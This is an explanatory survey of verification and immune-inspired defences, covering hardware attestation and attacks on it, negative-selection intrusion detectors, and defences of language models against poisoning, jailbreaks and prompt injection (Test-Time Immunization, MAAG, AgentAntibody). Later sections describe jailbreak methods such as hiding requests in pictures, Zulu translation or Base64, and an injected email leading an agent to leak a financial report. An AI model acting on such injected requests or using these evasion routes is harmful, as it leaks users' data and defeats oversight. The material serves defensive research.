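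The software can then sign the hashes of the weights, the input and the draft with a key that the report covers. This produces a hardware-rooted inference certificate, which the hospital can store with its record and the lawyer can check years later. Step 3 is easy to overlook, but if the report covers only the software, and that software loads any file it finds, the certificate does not show which model ran.

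Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 GPU slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%. Cai and colleagues regard such hardware as a promising way to prove which model a provider runs, but only providers can install it. For people who run models on their own machines, *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes a standard for personal computers and office workstations that includes cryptographic provenance. The standard is still a proposal, and the paper's first author has patents pending on several of its components.

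### Private Cloud Compute

Apple has put attestation into everyday use with Private Cloud Compute. This system runs on Apple's servers and handles requests from AI features that need larger models than the company's phones and computers can run. Its main purpose is to keep users' data from everyone, including Apple's staff.

According to Apple's June 2024 description, each server measures its software at startup. Apple records the measurements of every production release in a public, append-only transparency log. A user's device encrypts its request so that only servers whose attested software appears in the log can read it. Apple also promised to publish the software itself within 90 days so that researchers can inspect it.

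The log makes it hard for Apple to route one user's requests to a special version of the software. Apple would have to list that version publicly, where researchers could notice it, or the user's device would not send the data. Attestation without a log is weaker because the user has to trust the operator about which hash is correct.

Users still have to trust Apple a great deal, because it designs the chips, certifies their keys and runs the servers. Apple said it takes detailed images of the components before sealing each server, and has an outside observer monitor part of the process, to make the hardware harder to tamper with.

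### Attacks on trusted hardware

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on the protected environments of Intel and AMD server processors. All three used a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory:

- **Battering RAM** used a board that cost about $50 to redirect access to encrypted memory, on servers with DDR4 memory.
- **WireTap** recorded traffic to DDR4 memory and extracted the key that an Intel processor uses for attestation.
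- **TEE.fail** did something similar on newer servers with DDR5 memory, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The researchers also used stolen keys to undermine the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs.

The last two exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker who watches long enough can recognise repeated values and work out secrets. With an attestation key, an attacker can sign a report for any software. A dishonest vendor could then run model B on an unprotected machine and produce a valid certificate for model A.

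Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia said that physical security measures reduce the risk. Those answers are reasonable for a hospital that trusts its cloud provider to guard the building and wants protection from remote hackers. They are less helpful to the patient's lawyer, because she doubts the party that has access to the machines. None of the three attacks targeted Apple's servers, which use Apple's own chips.

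A hospital that relies on attestation should therefore ask who can open the server. It should also recompute a sample of the reports, because a report with a forged certificate might still fail a Token-DiFR check.

### Comparing the three

None of these methods shows that a draft is medically correct or that its prompt is trustworthy. TOPLOC detected the hidden vitamin advertisement because the checker knew what the prompt should have been. If the vendor puts the same advertisement in the prompt it declares, all three checks will pass, and somebody will have to read the prompt to notice it.

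| | Running it again | Zero-knowledge proof | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom one must trust | The checker and whoever keeps the log | Whoever confirms that the commitment belongs to the approved model | The chip's manufacturer and everyone with physical access to the server |
| Cost | One fast pass of the model per record checked | Minutes or more of heavy computation per proof | Usually under 7% on an H100, plus suitable hardware |
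| Delay | None for the draft, but the verdict comes later | Minutes to days before the proof is ready | Almost none |
| Privacy | The checker sees the weights, prompt and draft | The checker need not see the weights or the scan, but the vendor sees the scan | The operator can't read the scan unless it breaks the protection |
| What escapes | Records outside the sample, and changes as small as rounding errors | Outputs that nobody asked the vendor to prove | Certificates forged with a stolen key, and flaws in the approved software |

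## Artificial immune systems in computer security

Hashes, proofs and attestation all require somebody to specify the correct file or model in advance. Nobody can do this for much of what happens on the hospital's computers. For example, programs on the archive server behave slightly differently every day, and no publisher signs a description of their normal behaviour. Since the early 1990s, some computer scientists have looked for a solution in the body's immune system, which recognises most germs without having met them before.

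### What the designs borrow from biology

The body's innate defences, such as skin, mucus and inflammation, work in much the same way against many kinds of germ. The adaptive response is slower and more specific, and relies on white blood cells called lymphocytes, which include T cells and B cells. Each lymphocyte carries its own type of receptor, assembled partly at random, that binds to a small range of protein fragments.

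Some random receptors fit the body's own proteins ("self"), and a T cell with such a receptor could attack healthy tissue. T cells mature in an organ called the thymus, where they are exposed to most of the body's proteins. Those that bind to these proteins die, which immunologists call negative selection, and the rest leave to circulate through the body. Whatever they bind to later is probably foreign, or "non-self".

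Some of the body's proteins never appear in the thymus, so a few dangerous T cells get out. As a further safeguard, a T cell that binds to something needs a second signal, usually a sign of tissue damage, before it attacks, and it dies without that signal. When these safeguards fail, the immune system attacks the body, which is called autoimmunity. In computer security, autoimmunity means that a defence blocks legitimate activity.

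After an infection, some of the lymphocytes that recognised the germ survive as memory cells. If the same germ returns, they respond so quickly that the person may never feel ill.

### Negative selection as an algorithm

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, turned the work of the thymus into a program. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls this the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. The program's first use was to notice that a file had changed, which is what the hospital uses a hash for. It works like this:

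1. Split the file into strings of equal length. These are the self strings.
2. Generate a random string as a candidate detector.
3. Discard the candidate if it matches any self string, and otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough detectors.
5. From then on, keep comparing the file's strings with the detectors. None of the original strings matched a detector, so any match means that something has changed.

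Two strings match if they agree in at least r consecutive positions. If a match required identical strings, each detector would match only one of the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit strings.

The paper gives a small example with r = 2 and the self strings 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. The candidate 1000 fails because it agrees with 0000 in the last three positions. The candidate 1101 passes because it doesn't agree with any of the four strings in two neighbouring positions. If an intruder later changes 0011 to 0001, the new string agrees with 1101 in the last two positions, so the program raises an alarm. A change from 0011 to 0010 would go unnoticed because 0010 doesn't match 1101.

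### The number of detectors

Let m be the number of symbols in the alphabet (2 for bits) and l the length of each string. The probability that two random strings match is roughly

```
P_M ≈ m^(−r) · [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1]
```

For two random 32-bit strings and r = 8, any eight given positions all agree with probability 1/256. The run of agreement can start at the first bit or at any of the next 24. If it starts after the first bit, the bit before it must disagree, which halves the probability. The total is (1 + 24/2)/256, or about 0.051.

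If P_f is the acceptable chance of missing a random change to one string, the number of detectors needed is

```
N_R = −ln(P_f) / P_M
```

For a 10% miss rate, this gives 2.303/0.0508, or about 45 detectors. But most random candidates fail the test against the self strings. With N_S self strings, a candidate survives with probability (1 − P_M)^N_S, so the number of candidates needed is

```
N_R0 = N_R / (1 − P_M)^N_S
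```

With 50 self strings, about one candidate in 14 survives, and the program needs about 610 candidates. With 200 self strings, which amount to only 800 bytes of data, about one in 34,000 survives, and the program needs about 1.5 million. The number of candidates needed roughly doubles with every 13 additional self strings.

A larger r avoids most of this cost. Each detector then matches fewer strings, so more candidates survive, but the program needs more detectors for the same miss rate. These figures come from the same formulas:

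| r | Probability of a match | Detectors needed | Candidates for 50 self strings | Candidates for 200 self strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.051 | 45 | 610 | 1,500,000 |
| 9 | 0.024 | 94 | 320 | 13,000 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 196 | 350 | 2,100 |
| 11 | 0.006 | 410 | 540 | 1,300 |

Forrest and colleagues show that the search takes the least computation when P_M is about 1/N_S. The numbers of detectors and candidates then grow in proportion to the data. Computation grows exponentially only if r stays the same while the file grows.

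In 1,000 trials with 128 random self strings and r = 8, the program tried an average of 34,915 candidates to find 46 detectors, close to the predicted 33,561. The detectors caught 84% of changes to a single string, below the 91% the formula predicted. D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman (1997), in *A Distributed Approach to Anomaly Detection*, suggest that this is because the surviving candidates become more alike as the number of self strings grows, so their coverage overlaps.

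Real programs were easier to protect than random data. Forrest and colleagues infected a DOS program of 655 strings with a virus called TIMID. With r = 9, ten detectors caught the infection in all 100 trials. Finding those ten took about 7,300 candidates, whereas the formula for random strings would have predicted about 100 million. Real code is repetitive, so its strings rule out fewer candidates. The infection was also easier to detect because the virus altered dozens of strings and a detector had to match only one of them. Small changes were harder to detect. In another test, on a program represented as a list of instructions, 50 detectors caught a change to one instruction only 38% of the time.

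### Why not use a hash?

A hash detects any change to a file, including a deletion, which Forrest and colleagues say their method misses. Computing the hash takes only one pass over the file, and storing it takes 32 bytes. D'haeseleer and colleagues tested detectors on the 3.2 MB program file of the text editor Emacs. Their results suggest that catching half of all random changes to a single string would take 30,000 to 120,000 detectors.

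A hash needs less storage because it covers the whole file as one object. Detectors have to classify each string separately, so together they must hold some information about every self string. D'haeseleer and colleagues calculated the minimum for random data as log₂(1/P_f) bits per self string, where P_f is the miss rate, or about 3.3 bits for a 10% miss rate. This limits the 1994 paper's claim that a fixed number of detectors can protect a file of any size.

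Forrest and colleagues also argued that because each computer can generate its own detectors, an attacker who finds a gap on one computer can't rely on finding it on the next. If each of three computers independently misses 10% of changes, all three will miss the same change only 0.1% of the time. They also thought that generating detectors took so much computation that an intruder who changed a file could not produce a new set to fit it. This seems too optimistic, because she could delete the few detectors that match her change and replace them with copies of the others, which would take almost no computation. As with a hash, the hospital would have to keep the detectors where she can't change them.

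D'haeseleer and colleagues describe a checksum (a simpler relative of a hash) as a special case of their method, with one self string and one detector. With more of each, several computers can share the checking, and an alarm shows which part of the file changed. A Merkle tree does both without missing changes. Their better argument is that a hash reacts to every changed bit, whereas someone monitoring a changing system wants to ignore small, harmless differences.

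A hash is the better choice for a file that should never change, such as the approved weights of the hospital's model. The immune approach makes more sense for behaviour, which has no fixed correct value to hash. Both methods need a clean starting point.

### Learning how a program behaves

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues defined self as the normal behaviour of a running program. They recorded the program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or reserve memory. The full sequence of calls varies from run to run, but short stretches of it tend to recur.

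The paper's example starts from this normal sequence:

```
open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close
```

For each call, the monitor records which calls came one, two and three places later. For example, either `read` or `getrlimit` comes directly after `open`. If a new run has `open` instead of `mmap` in fourth place, four of its pairs are missing from the record, such as an `open` directly after another `open`. A sequence of eight calls contains 18 pairs at these distances, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

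Forrest and colleagues tested this on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 messages designed to cover its normal uses, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs. They then compared other runs with this record:

| What the computer was running | Mismatches (windows of six calls) |
|---|---|
| Other ordinary programs | 5–32% |
| Sendmail under an attack that adds text to a protected file | 4.1% |
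| Sendmail under an attack that overflows its memory | 1.5–4.2% |
| Sendmail under an attack through an old email alias | 0.3% |
| Sendmail during two failed attacks | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Sendmail with two accounts forwarding mail to each other in a loop | 1.8% |

The forwarding loop was a harmless mistake, yet it produced six times the mismatch rate of the alias attack. A high rate therefore shows that something unusual happened, but someone still has to find out whether it was an attack.

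These tests don't give a realistic false-alarm rate, because the researchers added to the record any mismatches that normal messages produced. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) also collected normal behaviour from people using a live system.

Some attacks don't disturb the sequence of system calls. If an intruder logs in with a stolen password, the programs run as usual. Forrest and colleagues also expected their monitor to miss attacks in which another program seizes a file before sendmail has restricted access to it. The monitor ignored the details of each call, such as which file the program opened.

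The monitor also stored the normal patterns directly and looked for anything else, instead of using negative selection. This worked because there were so few normal patterns.

*Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) later added an automatic response, which slows down a program's system calls when its behaviour looks abnormal. If the alarm is false, a short delay does less harm than stopping the program, but a long delay could still hold up a doctor who urgently needs a scan.

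### Detectors for a whole network

*Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) lists "no trusted components" and "imperfect detection" among the features of immune systems worth copying. LISYS, a network security system, applied both. It had no central computer whose failure would disable the rest, and each computer's detectors could catch some of what the others missed.

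In LISYS, which Hofmeyr and Forrest describe in *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System* (2000), a self string is a 49-bit code for a connection that normally occurs. The code identifies the two computers and the service they use, such as email. Hofmeyr and Forrest simulated a university network of 50 computers, each with 100 detectors. A detector goes through several stages:

1. The software generates the detector at random. If it matches any connection in the next four days, the software discards it.
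2. After that, it raises an alarm once it has counted ten matches. Its count falls by about one a day, so occasional matches seldom add up to an alarm.
3. An operator then has a day to confirm the alarm. If she doesn't, the software deletes the detector, much as a T cell dies without a second signal.
4. If she confirms it, the detectors that matched the connection most closely compete to become memory detectors, which need only one match to raise an alarm.
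5. Other detectors die at random, after two weeks on average. New ones replace them and train on recent traffic.

Hofmeyr and Forrest used 50 days of records from the real network as normal traffic. These records contained 3,900 different connections. They then replayed seven real incidents, mostly attempts to find weak services. LISYS detected all seven and raised 1.76 false alarms a day. Without the operator's confirmation, false alarms were about three times as common. In a separate test of memory, LISYS recognised 25% of 1,000 abnormal connections at first and 75% when they returned 20 days later.

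A working network would probably produce more false alarms than the simulation did. The simulation drew its normal traffic at random from the 3,900 known connections, so no legitimate connection was ever new. Hofmeyr and Forrest had also removed ordinary traffic to web and file servers, which have no stable self because they constantly communicate with new computers. The system would therefore miss an attack through the hospital's public website.

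An attacker could also avoid the alarm by making so few suspicious connections that no detector reaches ten matches. The third stage creates another danger, because if a real attack begins while the operator is on holiday, the software will delete the detectors that found it.

In *Revisiting LISYS*, Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman tested a simplified version of LISYS, without memory detectors or an operator's confirmation, on a network of six computers. They report detecting two of the five attacks in the first group, an attempt to overload another computer and an attack on a file server. They don't report detecting the other three, which targeted the firewall, remote logins and little-used services. The system easily detected a full scan of the network's ports. In another test, with a stealthy scan followed by a noisy one, it found nothing wrong in the first half of the data.

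Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest (2003), in *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System*, returned to the complete system, using 62 days of data from a network of 17 active computers. They report that their results confirm the earlier ones and that some of the immune mechanisms greatly improve performance. They treat LISYS as a form of one-class learning, in which a program learns from examples of normal behaviour but none of attacks. This is harder than ordinary classification because normal examples alone can't show how far normal behaviour extends.

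### IBM's digital immune system

At IBM, Jeffrey Kephart and colleagues concentrated on the response to new computer viruses. In the 1990s, antivirus programs mainly looked for signatures, short pieces of code that human experts had extracted from known viruses. IBM wanted to automate the experts' work, so that a cure could spread faster than the virus:

1. A program on a customer's computer notices a suspicious file and sends a copy to a central laboratory.
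2. The laboratory runs the file on an isolated machine, together with decoy programs for the virus to infect.
3. Software compares the infected decoys with the originals to find the code that the virus added.
4. It chooses part of that code as a signature, avoiding anything that is likely to occur in legitimate programs.
5. After testing the signature and a method of removing the virus, the laboratory sends both to the customer and then to everybody else.

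The decoys help because the laboratory knows exactly what they contained before the infection. Step 4 resembles the work of the thymus, with legitimate programs in the role of self. The stored signatures resemble memory cells.

IBM and the antivirus company Symantec later turned the design into a commercial product. *Artificial Immune Systems* (2010) counts Kephart's work among the alternatives to negative selection that still follow the self/non-self principle. Unlike the body or LISYS, IBM's design depends on a trusted central laboratory. Anyone who took over the laboratory could send harmful "cures" to every customer.

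### Clonal selection

When a B cell recognises a germ, it makes many copies of itself, some with mutated receptors. The copies that bind best multiply further. Clonal selection algorithms imitate this process. Leandro de Castro and Fernando Von Zuben published a well-known version in 2002.

Suppose the hospital has a recording of an attack and wants detectors that recognise it. The program scores 100 random detectors by how closely they match the recording, then makes many copies of the best ones. It changes a few bits in each copy, and more if the original was a poorer match. It keeps the best results, replaces the worst with new random detectors, and repeats.

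This directs the search towards useful detectors, whereas plain negative selection tries candidates at random. But the program needs a score to guide it, so it works better for attacks similar to known ones than for entirely new ones. Computer scientists already used a similar method, the genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by selection, mutation and usually crossover (combining parts of two candidates). Hofmeyr and Forrest note that the process in B cells closely resembles a genetic algorithm without crossover.

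### Danger theory and dendritic cells

Much of what enters the body, such as food, is foreign but harmless. In the 1990s, the immunologist Polly Matzinger argued that the immune system responds mainly to signs of damage, whatever their source. This "danger theory" suits computer security because most new behaviour on a network is legitimate. Hofmeyr and Forrest had already defined non-self as what is harmful, and they hoped to replace LISYS's human operator with an automatic measure of damage.

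Julie Greensmith, Uwe Aickelin and colleagues developed the best-known algorithm based on this theory. They modelled it on dendritic cells, which collect protein fragments and signs of damage in the body's tissues and present them to T cells. Each artificial cell collects the names of active programs, along with signals of danger (such as a burst of network errors) and of safety (such as steady traffic). Once it has enough signals, it labels every program whose name it has collected as "dangerous" or "safe", depending on which signals were stronger. If 80 of the 100 cells that collected a program's name labelled the program dangerous, its score is 0.8.

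A harmless program that runs during an attack can also get a high score. Collecting labels from many cells at different times reduces this problem, unless the harmless program always runs alongside the malicious one.

Somebody has to decide in advance which signals mean danger, though the method doesn't have to learn a complete picture of normal behaviour. An intruder who copies patient records may cause no errors or unusual traffic, in which case the algorithm would not detect the intrusion. The calculation resembles that of a simple statistical classifier, since each cell adds up weighted signals and compares the total with a threshold.

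### Changes that no detector can catch

Some abnormal strings are holes, meaning that every detector that matches them also matches a self string. Suppose r = 3, the self strings are 0010 and 1011, and an intruder produces 0011. A detector for 0011 must start with 001 or end with 011. Any detector that starts with 001 also matches 0010, and any that ends with 011 also matches 1011. Negative selection discards both kinds, so no detector can catch 0011.

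D'haeseleer and colleagues counted 518 million holes for 250 random 32-bit strings with r = 8. That is 12% of all possible strings, so the program cannot get the miss rate down to 10% however long it searches. With r = 9 they counted 2.2 million holes, and with r = 11 only 2,649.

Computers that all use the same matching rule have the same holes, so adding more computers doesn't help. LISYS therefore rearranged the bits differently on each computer, giving each one different holes. In simulations, this change let LISYS detect up to three times as many of the abnormal connections that resembled normal ones.

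Holes tend to lie close to self strings, which can be useful if the hospital wants to ignore small variations in normal behaviour. This is dangerous for files, because malicious code consists of the same kinds of instructions as legitimate code. D'haeseleer and colleagues point out that a virus is therefore more likely than a random string to fall into a hole.

### Whether the method can cope with real data

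In 2001, Jungwon Kim and Peter Bentley tried negative selection on more detailed network data, encoded as strings of 33 characters, each with ten possible values. According to a summary by Balthrop and colleagues, the program ran for a day with r = 4 without finding a valid detector. With r = 9 it found detectors easily, but each covered so little that Kim and Bentley could not generate enough of them. They concluded that the algorithm had "severe scaling problems", and later built negative selection into a clonal selection algorithm.

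The 1994 formula also indicates that r = 9 was hopeless, since a 10% miss rate would take about 100 million detectors. But it gives only about 9,000 for r = 5 and 91,000 for r = 6. Balthrop and colleagues mention tests only with 4 and 9, so a value in between might have worked. However, the formula assumes random data, and real traffic could behave differently. Each character also has ten possible values, so raising r by one cuts a detector's coverage about tenfold, and there may be no convenient middle value.

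Thomas Stibor and co-authors raised a more fundamental objection in 2005. They compared a newer form of negative selection, which uses numerical measurements instead of strings, with a one-class support vector machine, a standard statistical method that draws a boundary around normal examples. *Going back to our roots*, a review of the field, reports that the statistical method did as well or better, while the results of negative selection depended heavily on the chosen detector size. For strings, the analysis by Stibor and co-authors suggested that r must be close to the full length l to avoid a poor fit. Each detector would then cover very few strings, so the system would again need a very large number of detectors.

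Detectors can also be hard to interpret. *A hybrid artificial immune system and Self Organising Map for network intrusion* (2012) argues that a match between stretches of two bit strings has no intuitive meaning in terms of the network. If the hospital's system reports that 12 bits match, its security staff still have to work out what happened.

### Doing without the detectors

Michael Elberfeld and Johannes Textor answered the objection about how much computation detectors require by showing that a program can efficiently work out, without generating any detectors, what a complete set of them would report.

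A simplified matching rule shows why this is possible. Suppose each detector specifies only r neighbouring bits at a certain position and ignores the rest of the string. A complete set of such detectors raises an alarm exactly when a new string contains a stretch of r bits that no self string has at the same position. The program can therefore record the stretches that occur in self strings and look up those in each new string. A 32-bit string contains 25 stretches of 8 bits, so training on 200 strings requires recording 5,000 stretches, whereas random search under the original rule took 1.5 million candidates. The complete record needs at most 25 × 256 yes-or-no entries, or 800 bytes, however many strings the program is trained on.

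Full-length detectors require a more complicated calculation. D'haeseleer and colleagues had already found a way to generate these detectors in time proportional to the amount of data, but the memory their method needs doubles each time r increases by one.

Faster calculation answers the objection that negative selection takes too much computation, but it also weakens the case for using negative selection. *Implementing Immune Repertoire Models Using Weighted Finite State Machines* (2023) compares it with positive selection, which keeps the detectors that match normal strings. For the matching rules it considers, the two methods classify strings the same way if they use every possible detector. The program could therefore just as well store what is normal, as the system-call monitor did in 1996. Even a complete set of detectors has holes, so faster calculation doesn't remove them.

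The best remaining argument for generating detectors at random is that incomplete sets can still differ from one computer to another, which makes it harder for an attacker to find a change that every computer will miss. Several other features of LISYS, such as confirmation by an operator, memory of past attacks and regular retraining, don't depend on negative selection, so the hospital could combine them with an ordinary statistical method. Research on negative selection has continued, and *Negative Selection Algorithm Research and Applications in the last decade* (2021) cites applications to spam, industrial faults and attacks on internet-connected devices.

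### A self that changes

None of these algorithms can determine from unfamiliarity alone whether a change is legitimate. If the hospital installs new imaging software, its servers will make connections they have never made before, and an intruder may cause them to do the same. If the system keeps its old definition of self, it will raise false alarms until somebody retrains it, but if it adapts automatically, it may learn to classify the intruder's activity as normal.

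LISYS adapts by replacing old detectors with newly trained ones. Glickman and colleagues explain that the probability of a detector dying at each step sets the rate of change the system assumes. Shorter lifespans help LISYS adjust to new software, but they also leave more detectors in training at any time. Shortening the training to compensate makes false alarms more common. When Hofmeyr and Forrest cut the training period from four days to half a day, false alarms rose from 1.7 to 15 a day.

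An attacker can also exploit the training period. If she makes the same suspicious connection every day, the software will discard each new detector that matches it. Once the older detectors have died, only a memory detector can still catch her, and only if it matches her connection and an operator has confirmed that the connection is hostile.

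## Immune-inspired defences for models and agents

Since 2021, researchers have applied immune ideas to AI models themselves, which attackers may target through training data, a prompt or an email that an agent reads. Their systems usually have parts that correspond to antigens, antibodies and memory cells. In the body, an antigen is whatever the immune system recognises, and an antibody is a protein, released by B cells, that binds to a particular antigen. The hospital could use such systems to filter its training data or to protect the agent that manages its archive.

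### Filtering poisoned training data

*Preventing Model Poisoning Through Artificial Immune Networks* (Mohabir and Leung, 2025) proposes a defence against poisoned training data, based on a theory that B cells react to each other as well as to germs. In a typical network of this kind, the training examples are the antigens and a population of detectors are the antibodies. Detectors that match an example multiply and mutate, while detectors that resemble each other suppress one another. The surviving detectors form the network's memory, a compressed map of the data. The proposed defence removes or corrects examples that the network classifies as distorted.

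Mohabir and Leung argue that such networks can detect and neutralise the distortions. How well this works on a language model's training data depends on whether the poisoned data looks unusual. A document that turns into gibberish after a trigger phrase probably does, but a planted comment praising a company looks like thousands of genuine ones. Useful data can also look unusual, such as the hospital's scan of a very rare disease, which the model needs to learn from.

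*Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness* (Alavi, Akhoundi and Kouchmeshki, 2025) reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits in which an overly aggressive filter quarantined all the poisoned data but made the model perform worse.

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* uses cryptographic checks on the data, the training software and the model instead of a learned detector. These checks don't flag a rare disease as an attack, but they can't detect poisoning that happened before the data was signed. The hospital could use both, running the filter before it first hashes the data and the cryptographic checks from then on.

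### Retraining a model after a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Immunization*, treat successful jailbreaks as antigens and train the model to refuse similar ones:

1. When the model has written an answer, the software adds a special token, which it has trained to capture whether the answer is harmful. A small classifier reads the result from one of the model's middle layers.
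2. If the classifier detects a jailbreak, the software stores the prompt in its memory, together with a refusal.
3. It fine-tunes an adapter on these pairs, mixed with ordinary questions and answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The adapter plays the part of the antibody, and the response is a refusal the next time a similar prompt arrives.

The adapter changes only the layers after the one that the classifier reads, so the training doesn't disturb detection.

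Figstep, one of the attacks tested, hides a harmful request in a picture. It worked every time on an unprotected model with 7 billion parameters. With the defence, it worked in 1.4% of attempts, all in the first half of the test, and the model refused no ordinary requests. Against another picture-based attack, the defence cut the success rate from 99.8% to 1.0%, although refusals of ordinary requests rose from 0.2% to 2.3%.

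On Llama 3, the defence cut the success rate of a text attack with very long prompts from 94.3% to 1.0%, even though the detector caught only 40% of the jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues say the method works even with a weak detector, which is plausible because the model needs only a few examples to learn to refuse an attack. The 40% figure may also be unreliable. If the test contained 520 jailbreak prompts, as a related speed test did, and the figure covers only those that succeeded despite the defence, it is based on about five cases.

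Most of these tests repeated a single kind of attack, which suits a method that learns from repetition. A mixture of two picture-based attacks also seldom succeeded. But an attacker who knows about the training could try to use it to make the model refuse ordinary users' harmless questions. For example, if she gets the model to give a harmful answer to a harmless question about X-rays, the software may store that question with a refusal. The ordinary examples in the training mix would probably limit the effect.

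### Remembering attacks outside the model

MAAG, a jailbreak detector, keeps its memory outside the model and leaves the weights unchanged. Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, use a prompt's hidden state as the antigen. This is a list of numbers that one of the model's layers computes from the prompt. The antibodies are the stored hidden states of earlier prompts, some of them attacks and others benign. MAAG checks a new prompt as follows:

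1. It computes the prompt's hidden state h, using the layer where stored attacks and benign prompts differ most.
2. It retrieves the stored states most similar to h, and averages the attacks among them to get hᵃ and the benign ones to get hᵇ.
3. It gives the prompt a preliminary label of "jailbreak" if h is more similar to hᵃ than to hᵇ.
4. A language model drafts a reply, and another judges whether answering or refusing was right. They repeat this until the second model is satisfied.
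5. MAAG gives its final verdict, which is the immune response, and updates the memory.

The abstract reports 98% accuracy, but the detailed results are lower. Across five open models and six kinds of attack, accuracy averages 83%, ranging from 70% for Llama2-7B to 93% for Mistral-7B. On two of the models, MAAG detected only 19% of harmful requests translated into Zulu.

Even these figures seem to come from tests that contained only attacks, where a detector that flagged every prompt would score 100%. F1 scores normally reflect both missed attacks and false alarms, but those the paper reports for MAAG are almost exactly what the formula gives when there are no benign prompts. In separate tests that did include benign prompts, Leng and colleagues report almost no false alarms.

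It is also unclear how much the immune memory contributes. In a test whose figures match those for Llama2-7B, the two language models without the memory detected 88% of requests encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, while the complete system detected 60%. The memory alone detected none, so its wrong verdicts may have caused the two models to miss more requests. Averaged over all six attacks, accuracy was 71% without the memory and 70% with it. The memory looks more useful when attacks recur, since detection improved over ten rounds of attacks and stayed flat when Leng and colleagues switched off the updates.

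### AgentAntibody and rules that nobody wrote down

An AI agent also faces prompt injection, in which an email or document contains instructions meant for the agent. Many defences check whether such an instruction fits the user's task. Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTANTIBODY* that a harmful instruction may also fit the task.

In their example, a user tells an agent to handle incoming requests for a quarterly financial report. Someone outside the company then emails to ask for it. Sending the report would complete the task, but the user wants the agent to ask before sharing internal documents with outsiders, and has never told the agent this.

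AgentAntibody tries to learn such unwritten rules from experience. It first uses a language model to find every passage in the email that could influence the agent, whether harmful or not. Each passage is an antigen, which the model describes in three fields:

| Field | Description of the request in the example |
|---|---|
| Intent | Make the agent disclose internal financial material |
| Mechanism | An outsider presents the disclosure as a routine request |
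| Effect on the goal | Sending the report advances the task, which doesn't specify who may receive it |

Weng and colleagues call this description an epitope, after the part of an antigen that an antibody binds to. It omits names and addresses so that a rule learned from one email can apply to a different sender and document.

An antibody is a stored record with its own epitope, a response and a threshold for using it. It also lists conditions that suggest a violation and exceptions that rule one out. The library of antibodies is the memory. AgentAntibody retrieves the records that seem most relevant, and a language model compares each of them with the passage. The matching score is

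```
C = (s_i + s_m + s_g)/3 · G
```

where s_i, s_m and s_g, each between 0 and 1, measure how well the passage fits the antibody's intent, mechanism and effect on the goal. G is 0 if any exception applies. Otherwise it is the share of the antibody's conditions that hold, or 1 if it has none.

In the example, the three scores are 1.00, 0.75 and 1.00. The antibody has two conditions: that the material would leave its trusted circle and that the user hasn't authorised this. Both hold, so G is 1 and C is 0.92, above the threshold of 0.75. If only one had held, C would have been 0.46 and the antibody would not have matched. If the user had approved the disclosure, an exception would have applied and C would have been 0.

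The response affects only the risky action. The agent is not allowed to email the report to that address until the user agrees, but it can still find the report and ask her. Other antibodies remove a passage from what the agent reads or change the agent's plan.

### How an antibody changes

After the agent acts, the user can mark an action as a successful attack or as one that the system wrongly blocked. What happens next depends on whether an antibody was involved:

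- If an attack succeeded and no antibody matched, the system creates one from the description of the passage.
- If an antibody matched but the attack still succeeded, the system first strengthens its response.
- If an antibody blocked a legitimate action, the system narrows it by adding an exception, making its description more specific or raising its threshold.
- If the system blocked something and the user gave no feedback, it mainly records that the antibody was used. It doesn't treat its own decision as proof of an attack.

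A validator then checks the proposed change. It removes names, addresses and other details that would tie the antibody to one incident. For a new or strengthened antibody, it also checks that a paraphrase of the passage would still match. Finally, it replays the incident to see whether the changed antibody handles it correctly. If any check fails, the library stays as it was.

### What AgentAntibody achieved

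Weng and colleagues tested AgentAntibody with four language models on three benchmarks. AgentDojo contains realistic tasks with tools. AgentDyn has longer, open-ended tasks in which some outside instructions are helpful. LatentBoundaryBench, which the team wrote, contains 200 cases about sharing documents and making payments. Its attacks fit the user's goal but break one of four unstated rules. The tests included 720 attacks per model across the three benchmarks.

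The main score combines the share of attacks that failed (S) with the share of the users' tasks that the agent completed despite the attack (T):

```
score = 2·S·T / (S + T)
```

Starting with an empty library, AgentAntibody averaged 81.1% on a measure that gives 0 to a defence that stops every attack by refusing all work. The best competing defence, MELON, averaged 36.6%.

| Benchmark | AgentAntibody | Best competing defence | No defence |
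|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 79.0% | 70.4% | 60% |
| AgentDyn | 68.6% | 41.4% | 55% |
| LatentBoundaryBench | 95.7% | 13.2% | 13% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's published rates and does not appear in the paper itself. Agents with no defence would average about 43%, which is better than MELON, because MELON stopped most attacks but also stopped the agents from finishing much of their work. The gap between 81.1% and 36.6% therefore partly reflects how badly the competitors did on this measure.

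The gap is even wider on LatentBoundaryBench. The defences could look up facts, such as whether a recipient belonged to the organisation, but nobody told them the rule. AgentAntibody received feedback that it could learn the rule from, while its competitors received none and were not designed to learn. The result shows that feedback helps a system learn a user's unstated rules, but not how AgentAntibody compares with another system that learns from the same feedback.

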